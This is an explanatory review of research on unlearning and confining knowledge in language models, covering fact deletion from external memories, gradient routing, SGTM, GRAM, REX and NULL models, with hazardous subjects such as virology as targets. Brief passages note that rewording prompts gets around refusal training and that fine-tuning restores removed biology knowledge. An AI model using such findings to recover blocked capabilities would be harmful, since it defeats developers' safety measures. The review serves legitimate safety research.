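Engram is a poor candidate for deleting facts one at a time because unrelated sequences can share a row, and each sequence draws on several rows. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that a RAG system retrieves raw text, while an Engram-style memory retrieves vectors and adds them directly to the model's internal state. A developer could erase the rows that "Napoleon Bonaparte" points to, but could not read their contents or avoid affecting other phrases that use them. Feldman and colleagues likewise object to in-network memories in general because people cannot directly inspect or edit them.

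### An audit of 12,228 deletions

If an LMLM still answers correctly after a deletion, either its weights supplied the answer or the database did. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the two. Working at the University of California, Berkeley, they took the released LMLM with 382 million parameters and asked it each question under three conditions:

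- The database is intact and lookup is on.
- The fact is gone from the database and lookup is on.
- The fact is gone from the database and lookup is off.

A correct answer with lookup off counts as parametric leakage, L(f) = 1, because it can only have come from the weights. An answer that is correct with lookup on but wrong with lookup off counts as retrieval-mediated, R(f) = 1. The averages of L and R over all the facts add up to almost exactly the share of questions that the model still answers correctly after deletion.

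Raeesi and Roed used the database released with the LMLM and built twelve more, covering countries, politicians and sports in four versions each. The plain version contains each fact once, and the alias version lists it only under alternative names. The paraphrase version, which they call Noise, adds entries with the same answer but a differently worded subject. The near-miss version, which they call Collision, adds entries about the same subject with a different answer.

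To delete a fact, the researchers removed its entry and every entry that stated it under a listed alias of the subject, relation or value, then checked that none remained. They ran 12,228 tests of deletion, covering 2,038 facts with six styles of prompt: a direct question, a reworded question, a question with some context, a sentence with a blank to fill in, a text to continue, and a question preceded by worked examples.

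With lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 14 times. With lookup on, the results depended heavily on the database:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookup on | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | 46% | 0.7% | about 2% |
| Plain | 33% | 3.7% | about 11% |
| Near-miss | 46% | 7.2% | about 16% |
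| Alias | 33% | 6.2% | about 19% |
| Paraphrase | 33% | 13.6% | about 41% |

The final column divides accuracy after deletion by accuracy before it. This ratio is a better measure of how well deletion works than accuracy after deletion alone, because the system answered only a third of these questions correctly even with the complete database. Deletion reduced accuracy to 13.6%, about two-fifths of its original level.

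After deletion, the share of correct answers varied little across the six styles of question, from 6.1% for fill-in-the-blank sentences to 9.9% for direct questions. This is encouraging because rewording a question is a standard way around refusal training, but none of the six styles was a serious attempt to extract a deleted fact.

### Deleting the capital of the United States

One of the countries databases shows how a deleted answer comes back. Before deletion it contains this entry:

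(United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C.

The researchers delete the entry along with its listed aliases. A user then asks for the capital, and the model sends its usual query. The search program can no longer find the original entry, so it returns the most similar one that remains. In the paraphrase version, that is:

(Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C.

The model copies the value and answers correctly. The deletion procedure had not removed this entry because neither its subject nor its relation was on the list of aliases.

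In the near-miss version, the most similar remaining entry is (United States, Largest City) → New York City. The model copies that value too and outputs New York City as the capital. Deletion has removed the right answer, but the user gets a false one with no warning. That would be a serious fault in a system people rely on for facts.

With the plain databases, which have no planted paraphrases, 3.7% of answers were still correct after deletion. Some of these may be coincidences. If someone deleted France's currency from a database of countries, the search might find Germany's entry instead, and the model would correctly answer "euro".

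### How far to trust the survival rates

The paraphrase figure of 13.6% averages three different results. In the politicians database, the system got almost nothing right before deletion, so there was little to remove. In the sports database, a score for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from about 44% to 5%. In the countries database, it fell only from about 58% to 36%, so roughly three-fifths survived. The countries database accounts for about nine in ten of the surviving answers. Paraphrases can clearly defeat deletion, but the evidence that they often do comes mostly from one small database that the researchers designed to make deletion fail.

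The low rate on the released database is also uncertain because it comes from 100 facts, with only 4 of 600 answers correct after deletion. Raeesi and Roed leave a test at full scale, 54.6 million entries, to future work. A database of that size, with millions of relation labels chosen by a model, could easily state the same fact in several ways.

The audit's search settings probably also raised the survival rates. The original LMLM returns "unknown" when no entry reaches the similarity threshold of 0.6, but the audit's search program returned the closest entry anyway. A strict threshold would have blocked some of these answers, though "seat of government" may be similar enough to "capital" to pass. Raeesi and Roed suggest varying the threshold and the search method to measure their effect.

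People delete a record to remove the fact it states, but paraphrases of that fact can remain in other records. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary RAG systems. A duty not to disclose something usually concerns a statement, but these systems enforce it by removing documents or restricting access to them, so they can appear to comply while still disclosing the statement in an answer.

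Raeesi and Roed propose deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target, so that paraphrases go too. The distance is hard to choose, because a narrow radius would miss paraphrases and a wide one would remove harmless facts. For example, the search program ranked the entry for the largest city in the United States next after the capital. They also suggest storing each fact once and making its other names and wordings point to that record. This would make deletion much simpler, but someone would first have to recognise which entries state the same fact. They tested neither idea.

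Both remedies deal only with entries that resemble the deleted one. The audit did not test whether a model can deduce a deleted fact by combining several dissimilar entries.

### Do the weights lack the fact?

Raeesi and Roed interpret the 0.11% leakage rate as showing that the model behaves almost as if it had never seen the deleted facts. They may be right, but the rate could also be low because switching lookup off takes away the model's usual way of answering. During training, a lookup came before every marked fact, so the model had little practice in stating these facts without one. In the audit's example of leakage, the disabled lookup returns "unknown". A model trained to copy whatever a lookup returns might write "unknown" even if its weights could supply the answer.

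The scoring could also miss some knowledge. A leaked answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, so the right name in a longer sentence would count as wrong. On the plain countries database, when the model had a text to continue and lookup was off, it never produced an exact match, but its output contained 18% of the words in the correct answers, versus 3% with lookup on. Some of this may be chance, but an exact-match score of zero does not show that the answers were absent from the model's output.

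Tests with more lenient scoring find much more knowledge in the weights. In T-REx, a model completes short factual statements, and an answer counts if it appears within the first five words. Zhao and colleagues report the following scores for their 382-million-parameter models, and Feldman and colleagues for their 360-million-parameter ones:

| Model | Lookup on | Lookup off | Ordinary model of the same size |
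|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | 58.1% | 38.5% | 52.0% |
| Co-LMLM | 47.4% | 27.4% | 46.3% |

Without its database, the LMLM still achieved about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score. This doesn't mean that its weights held three-quarters of the facts, because some T-REx statements give strong hints, such as one where the model must supply the occupation of a man described as Indian, and others concern common knowledge that the design deliberately leaves in the weights. But the gap between 38.5% and 0.11% is a good reason not to treat the audit's figure as a measure of everything the weights contain.

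Some evidence comes from the model's probabilities rather than its answers. Zhao and colleagues tracked how much probability a model gave to the returned values as it trained on the invented authors. The loss on these values fell quickly with ordinary training, which suggests memorisation, but stayed high with masking. This supports the claim that masking reduces memorisation. However, the loss was measured only at the positions that masking excludes from the training objective, so the model might predict the facts better elsewhere in a sentence.

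Further training would be a stronger test. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and found that the models also recovered others. A similar experiment on an LMLM could show whether it leaks little because it lacks the knowledge or only because it is answering in an unfamiliar way. Raeesi and Roed tested a single released model without training it further, and did not compare its answers with those of an ordinary model of the same size.

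That comparison matters because small models don't memorise many rare facts. On PopQA, Feldman and colleagues found that the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored 13.5% with lookup off, while an ordinary model scored 16.2%. Co-LMLM scored 46.5% with lookup on, but very little of that gain reflects knowledge that an ordinary model would have stored. A much larger model could memorise more from the few mentions that the annotator missed, so the audit's leakage rate may not hold for models the size of today's leading systems.

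The facts in these experiments are also unusually easy to move to an external memory. An LMLM's database holds short values such as a date, a place or an occupation, and the audit tested only such facts, in English. Zhao and colleagues say their method does not yet cover longer, less structured knowledge. Co-LMLM's free-text entries are more flexible, but its annotators still mark the shortest piece of text that answers a question. An explanation of why Napoleon lost at Waterloo has no single value to mask and look up, so much of it would stay in the ordinary training text, and the model would store it in its weights.

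## Can a dangerous subject be confined to removable parts of a network?

A developer who wants to block knowledge that has to stay in the network's weights must control where training stores it. Boglioni and colleagues did this on a small scale for their invented people. Other researchers have done it for whole subjects, including biology and virology, and in small models the results come close to those of never training on the subject. The separation is less clean in large models that have already learned the subject.

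### Gradient routing

After each prediction, the training program calculates how much every unit in the network contributed to the error, working backwards from the last layer to the first. These values, called gradients, determine how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to block some gradients depending on the text, so that text about a chosen subject updates only designated weights. The developer can delete those weights after training.

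In simplified notation, the gradient D at a unit v is

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every unit u that receives v's output, and ∂u/∂v measures how strongly u responds to v. In ordinary training every α equals 1. In gradient routing the developer chooses α for each piece of text, and a value of 0 stops the gradient at that connection. The model still predicts with the whole network, because α affects only the backward calculation.

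In one of the first experiments, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through at only one of the many numbers that make up the model's internal state in layers 6 to 18. They checked which tokens were most closely tied to that number. "California" came first, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were also near the top, although the researchers had restricted gradients only for "California".

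Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that routing a little text creates features in the designated part that are also useful for related text. When later training text mentions Oregon, those features already reduce the model's error, so training does less to build the same knowledge into the rest of the network.

Data filtering has a serious problem because nobody can label every dangerous passage. A filtered model learns from whatever the filter missed and may store it anywhere in its weights. If absorption is reliable, it solves this problem, because much of what the model learns from unlabelled passages should end up in the designated weights and be deleted with them.

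To test this, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict the 20% that mention forests, trees or woodland. In their method, gradient routing, they added extra neurons, routed words in the forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the removal that best withstood retraining on 64 forest stories. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But routing more text made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

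They also tested DEMix, an older design in which forest stories and other stories use separate MLPs. It failed whenever any labels were missing, because the unlabelled forest stories trained the other MLP. This fits the proposed explanation of absorption, under which the designated part must be active when the model reads unlabelled text.

A larger test was less convincing. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to designated neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. They repaired it with a little web text and then retrained it on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. The removal was selective only after the repair, and the difference was small.

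### Cutting biology out of a Wikipedia model

*Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025, introduces a variant called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, where that subject was biology, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Training follows three rules:

- On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights update.
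- On a sample of text labelled as other subjects, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all remaining text, the whole network trains as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The first rule differs slightly from the original method, in which Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients inside the network and so also changed the signals reaching weights further back. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the updates to weights outside the reserved part. The paper reports that this does less damage to other knowledge and lets less of the unwanted subject into the other weights.

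The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, and those labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with the weak filter, which removes only these articles, and with the broader strict filter. Among models with the same loss on general topics, those trained with SGTM had the highest loss on biology.

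SGTM probably beat the filters because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. The weak filter leaves those articles in, so the model learns biology from them, while the strict filter removes them, along with the medicine and chemistry they contain. The SGTM model fell between the two filtered models on these neighbouring subjects but was worse at biology than both. SGTM took 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

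The researchers then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched a model with nothing removed. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal state. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 92 million after either SGTM or strict filtering. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model had to relearn the subject almost from the beginning.

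SGTM's small lead over weak filtering is less meaningful because the SGTM model was slightly worse overall. When the researchers started from an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, which had the same general loss as the SGTM model, the two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

### When the labels are wrong

Labels for hazardous text are poor in practice. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier. It catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

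The Wikipedia test had an unknown number of natural labelling errors, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so those stories trained the whole network as usual.

To measure how much Spanish reached the other weights, they first trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This let them convert any loss on Spanish into a number of Spanish tokens seen in ordinary training. They define leakage as

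leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from the missed text as it would from any other.

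Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This decline is encouraging because mislabelled text may undermine filtering more in larger models, which can learn more from a few examples.

The same experiments gave more direct evidence of absorption. In a trained SGTM model with all masking switched off, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, while English text mostly updated the others. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the weights outside the reserved part. The researchers suspect that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

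Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, however. The two languages have largely different vocabularies, whereas virology shares most of its words with the rest of medicine. The researchers also chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as biology in an unusual format, and there may be too few labelled examples of that kind for absorption to work. SGTM also made the model somewhat worse at English. Its English loss was about the same as that of a model trained with 99% of the Spanish filtered out, when that model was 80% of the way through training.

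### GRAM: a module for each subject

SGTM reserves one set of weights for one subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method Roland and colleagues published in 2026, handles several subjects at once by adding a small MLP for each beside the main MLP in every layer. The output of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main MLP, or core, which is always on. Each other module belongs to one subject and has a switch m, which is 1 (on) or 0 (off). If E₂ is the virology module, setting m₂ to 0 in every layer removes its contribution completely.

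When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always updates, but the core and the other shared weights update only with a set probability, which is 0.5 in the main experiment. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights always update. A randomly chosen module is also on for one in five batches of general text, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

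### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues needed to compare removal across subjects and model sizes. The raw loss is awkward for this, because reducing it becomes harder as training continues, so an equal difference in loss can represent very different amounts of learning. They therefore convert each loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it:

compute ratio = S(loss of the tested model) / S(final loss of an ordinary model)

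S(ℓ) is the number of steps that an ordinary model of the same size, trained on everything, needs to reach the loss ℓ. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology reaches 2.7 at step 6,000 and 2.5 at the end. A GRAM model that has a loss of 2.7 with its virology module off then has a compute ratio of 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 or higher for a subject the developer wants to keep, while lower is better for a removed subject.

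Much of what lowers the model's loss on a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its knowledge of virology.

The researchers first tested GRAM on simple children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model. They gave four of 48 topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules. They compared GRAM with separately trained filtered models and with two cheaper methods. In the adapter method, the developer trains a model on everything except the four topics, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the unwanted text. The average compute ratios were:

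| Method | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering gave practically the same results here. Retraining on a small sample of the removed stories almost completely reversed MaxEnt. The model with adapters had the lowest figures for removed topics, but it was also worse at ordinary stories.

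One sample prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continues the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module is turned off, the model still writes a coherent story, but it has no aliens, and Samuel sees tiny robots working in the fields instead.

### Real subjects, larger models and missing labels

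The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM roughly matched filtering at keeping general ability and permitted subjects while removing the rest, and it took one training run instead of the five that filtering needed.

Adapters did about as well as GRAM and also took one training run, so with complete labels there is little reason to prefer GRAM unless a user needs several subjects at once. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same when its other modules were also on, while adapters generally did worse when several were on together. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 possible versions of the model. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better than adapters do.

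They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM, while the ratio on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model, so the removal gap widened. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mainly by learning general language, which it can get from any text, and that a larger model already has the language and needs the physics papers to improve further.

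This is the best evidence so far that confinement does not get worse with size. It is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combines updates from different batches, and its performance on virology rose above the trend. They believe different settings would return it to the trend but have not shown this.

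GRAM's clearest advantage came when labels were missing. The researchers withheld half of the labels when training 400-million-parameter models. GRAM trained every module and the core together on the unlabelled text, while filtering and the adapter method treated it as general text. With all four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering.

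This large difference agrees with the SGTM results. Roland and colleagues also attribute it to absorption, although they have not tested this explanation directly. GRAM needed a different architecture to achieve it, with modules one-eighth of their usual width. A developer who doesn't know how many labels are missing may find it hard to choose the right module size.

### REX: moving knowledge out of a finished model

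SGTM and GRAM have to be in place when training begins, which is no help to a developer who already has a large model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move a subject into new, removable parts of a finished model. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works on mixture-of-experts models. In these models each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token:

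y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts that the router ranks highest

Here x is the token's internal state, Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. For each token, a layer uses eight of them, plus one that is always on.

REX has four stages:

1. The developer counts how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text. In each layer, the eight experts with the largest difference are copied to make new ones, and the originals are weakened.
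2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones and cannot use the new ones. Two extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep ordinary text away from them.
3. The developer cuts out the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining ones.
4. The developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model in the ordinary way, and cuts them out again before release.

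The clean-up in stage 3 is essential. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Cutting out the new experts lowered this only to 62.9%, so the other weights could still answer many of the questions. The clean-up lowered it to 32.4%. Applying the same clean-up to the original model, without moving the knowledge first, gave 41.6%. Before any fine-tuning, moving the knowledge therefore lowered the score about nine points more than RMU alone.

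The new experts hold a lot of biology knowledge, however. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. On another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. Evidently, the new experts and the old weights can each supply many of the same answers.

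REX's main advantage appears after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. Its WMDP biology scores were:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best rival method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
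| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then cut | 32.4% | 42.8% |

RMU lost most of its effect even though the fine-tuning text was not about biology, while REX stayed largely effective when the new experts were attached during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends biology-related text to these experts, so the updates that would restore the knowledge are made there and removed with them. Across three models and two subjects, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning among the methods that left a usable model, though the margin varied a lot. On Intern-S2, fine-tuning still raised REX's biology score from 29.6% to 55.0%.

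REX protects against the developer's own fine-tuning much better than it is likely to protect against other people's fine-tuning of an open-weight model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts and would have to fine-tune it without them. In the test closest to this situation (the third row of the table), the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had been before the clean-up. The same happened on Intern-S2, which scored 64.3% before the clean-up and 64.6% after fine-tuning. On the third model, Gemma 4, the clean-up still had some effect after fine-tuning. For biology, then, the clean-up seems to have mostly suppressed what was left in the old weights, and later training brought it back.

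### What gating adds, and what it risks

A company hosting a model could serve all its customers with that one model by switching GRAM's modules on or off for each account. A hospital's account might have virology on, a security firm's might have cybersecurity on, and everyone else's would have neither. Each module adds at most 10% to the active MLP weights.

No jailbreak can switch on a module that only the company's software controls, although a user could still reach any knowledge that had leaked into the core. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the modules could also help with monitoring, since strong activity in one would show that a user was drawing on that subject.

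But the blocked knowledge is still on the server. Roland and colleagues tried replacing a module's on-off switch with a dial between 0 and 1. As they turned it up, performance on that subject rose smoothly to nearly the level of an ordinary model, while general performance did not change. This could be useful for granting partial access, but it also shows that changing a setting is enough to restore most of the blocked ability. A fault in the permissions software could give the wrong customer access, and a thief who copied the weights would get every module.

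Access can also be granted or denied only for a whole module. A vaccine researcher with access to the virology module gets everything in it, including anything dangerous that the research does not require.

If no user needs a subject, deleting it is safer than gating it. SGTM and REX also allow the arrangement that Li and colleagues describe, in which only approved users get the full version of the model. That version needs the same protection as a gated model, but an error in a public user's permissions can no longer expose it.

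### Subjects that overlap

All these methods rely on being able to separate a subject from related ones. Roland and colleagues accept that this may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Cloud and colleagues say that removing a capability may unavoidably harm related ones, but that routing could make this trade-off more efficient.

GRAM has a setting that makes this exchange visible, the probability that text on a special subject also updates the shared weights. In the children's stories test, the compute ratios at its two extremes were:

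| Probability | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting special text train the whole network improves the model on every topic, including those the developer wants to remove. Preventing this makes removal more effective but worsens the model on topics it should keep. Roland and colleagues chose values between 0.3 and 0.5 as a compromise.

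REX's damage falls mainly on neighbouring subjects. On Intern-S2, accuracy on the biology and health questions in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, was 68.2% after cutting out the new experts and cleaning up, compared with 85.8% after the clean-up alone. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%. Jin and colleagues count this in REX's favour because the knowledge close to the target really does leave the model, but that loss would also make the model less useful to a medical student.

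### Training and testing outside the laboratory

After the main training, developers normally post-train a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. The REX results suggest that the order matters, since fine-tuning restored much less biology when the removable parts were attached. GRAM starts from a cleaner separation than REX, so it may be less vulnerable, but this needs testing.

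It is also uncertain whether confinement works in larger models. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and the largest SGTM model has 254 million. REX has worked on models with 26 and 35 billion parameters, which are closer in size to the models people use, but it starts with knowledge that is already spread through the network.

The measures also differ. The SGTM and GRAM results rest on the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text about a subject, not whether it can answer questions or help someone carry out a task. The SGTM models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, but their higher loss was spread across many biology tokens, so it did not come from a few very bad predictions. REX's results rest mainly on WMDP and share the weaknesses of its multiple-choice format.

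The retraining tests were limited too. Roland and colleagues retrained each GRAM model on about half a million tokens per removed subject in the real-data experiments. They expect someone with much more text or computing power to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

Finally, the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Alex Cloud, who co-led the original work on gradient routing, also co-wrote the SGTM and GRAM papers. The REX team, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is separate and tried SGTM's masking rule inside its own method. On Intern-S2, the biology score with that rule alone was 68.4% after the new experts were removed, compared with 64.3% for the full method before clean-up. This is weak evidence about SGTM, which was designed for training from scratch, but it shows how much harder it is to confine a subject to removable parts once a model has already learned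 it.

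## What does a model still know if it never saw the material?

The methods for confining a subject all aim to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that subject. If one of them worked perfectly and left nothing behind in the other weights, the cleaned model would match the baseline retrained without that subject. But the baseline was still trained on millions of other documents, so the cleaned model could answer any question that the baseline can answer from those.

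### The limit of removing a source

Let D be the training data, S the source that the developer wants to remove, and K(D) the set of facts that a model trained on D gets right. After a perfect removal the model knows K(D ∖ S), where D ∖ S is everything in D except S. The facts it has lost are

K(D) ∖ K(D ∖ S)

These are only the facts that the model could not get right without S. It can still get every other fact in S right, however good the removal method is.

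Suppose S is a biography that gives Napoleon's birthplace. If a travel guide gives it too, "Ajaccio" stays in K(D ∖ S). Even if the developer also removes the guide and every other text that states the birthplace, the model may have read that Ajaccio's airport is named after Napoleon. Airports are often named after local people, so "Ajaccio" is a good guess. His birthplace is then an inferable fact, meaning one that the retrained baseline gets right without having seen the source that states it.

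To get below this limit, the developer has to remove a larger set of documents, R, so that "Ajaccio" is no longer in K(D ∖ R). R must contain every statement of the fact and enough of the evidence for it. The evidence is much harder to find, because nobody screening for birthplaces would flag an article about an airport. Removing such articles would also deprive the model of some harmless knowledge about airports.

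The developer could instead train the model to avoid the answer, which can push its score below the baseline's. This is a form of suppression and has the same weaknesses. A model that picks "Ajaccio" much less than 25% of the time on a four-option question must still have some way of recognising it as the right answer.

This argument is close to a tautology, and it doesn't show how much a model that never saw the material can still infer. If few facts can be inferred, the limit hardly matters in practice.

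### A switch for every Wikipedia article

The obvious way to measure the limit is to retrain a model without some source and test it on that source's facts. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) did this for Wikipedia articles in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They also built a model, called a NULL, in which any single article can be switched off without retraining.

GRAM gives each subject a module of its own, which would be impractical for six million articles. In a NULL, the articles share neurons in different combinations. Each MLP layer has 500 backbone neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article turns on 100 sink neurons, and a random number generator that starts from the article's title picks which ones. The layer multiplies the activity of its neurons by a mask:

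h = m(s) ⊙ f(x)

Here f(x) is the activity of all 8,500 neurons, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask m(s) for article s is 1 for the backbone neurons and the article's own sinks, and 0 for the other 7,900. Two articles share only 1.25 sink neurons on average, so even articles on closely related subjects have almost separate sinks.

The facts separate between the backbone and the sinks without anyone labeling them, which Ghosal and colleagues explain by interference. When the model reads a fact that only one article states, training updates both the backbone and that article's sinks. Updates from other articles then disturb what the backbone has learned, but only about one article in 80 uses any given sink neuron, so the sinks learn the fact sooner. Once they have, the model predicts the fact well, training has little left to correct, and traces of the fact in the backbone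 fade. The backbone learns facts that many articles state because those facts keep coming up.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter NULL on seven passes through about 6 million Wikipedia articles. This did not noticeably reduce its general ability. It averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. To remove an article, they turned off that article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar article.

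### Measuring whether the model knows a fact

The researchers took factual sentences from the articles and had GPT-5 turn each one into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible wrong answers. They scored the model by its truth ratio:

TR = P(a | q)^(1/|a|) / average over wrong answers w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|)

P(a | q) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer a after the question q, where a is a version of the correct answer and |a| is its length in tokens. Long answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and the exponent 1/|a| corrects for this.

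In an invented example, a model completes "Napoleon was born in ___" with "Ajaccio" with probability 0.09. Because "Ajaccio" is two tokens long, its corrected value is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. Suppose the corrected values for the wrong answers Bastia, Calvi and Corte are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.06, which average 0.12. The truth ratio is then 0.3 / 0.12 = 2.5. If removing an article lowered the corrected value for Ajaccio to 0.06 without changing the others, the ratio would fall to 0.5.

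Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1. This is a low threshold because the right answer only has to score higher than the average wrong one. A model can pass by chance, or even while scoring one of the wrong answers above the right one.

### Unique, shared and inferred facts

The researchers used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to find facts that appear in several articles. They then divided the remaining facts by whether a model retrained without the article still got them right:

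| Class of fact | Articles that state it | Retrained without the article | Article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One | Not known | Not known |
| Inferred | One | Known | Known |
| Shared | Several | Known | Known |

The paper's main result, shown in the last two columns, is that turning off an article's sinks had nearly the same effect on the average truth ratio in each class as never training on the article. Two conventional unlearning methods did far worse, damaging shared facts about as fast as facts found only in that article.

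The inferred facts are the direct evidence for the limiting argument. Only one article states them, and the model still ranks the right answer above the alternatives even though it never trained on that article. A better removal method would not help, because the retrained model contains nothing from the article to remove.

Ghosal and colleagues do not say what share of the article-specific facts is inferred rather than unique. In a random sample of 200 article-specific facts, most truth ratios fell towards zero when the sinks were off, while some stayed high. So inferred facts seem to be a minority in Wikipedia. Their share could be quite different in a technical subject, where many facts follow from general principles.

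It is also unclear how many of these facts the model infers. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that it works them out from shared knowledge or from the most similar article. But some may themselves be shared facts, because the program that looks for repeated facts could miss one that another article states in very different words. Others could be lucky guesses, given the low bar. If an article said that a footballer called Jean-Baptiste was born in France, a model could get that right from his name alone.

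A developer who wants to remove the answer needs a different remedy for each explanation. If the model saw a reworded statement, the developer has one more document to delete. If the model inferred the answer, the developer has to find the evidence it used. If the model is guessing from a first name, the developer would have to remove its knowledge of French names.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

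The Wikipedia test removes one small source at a time. In another test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web pages plus all seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and gave each cluster its own sinks, treating the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web pages alone.

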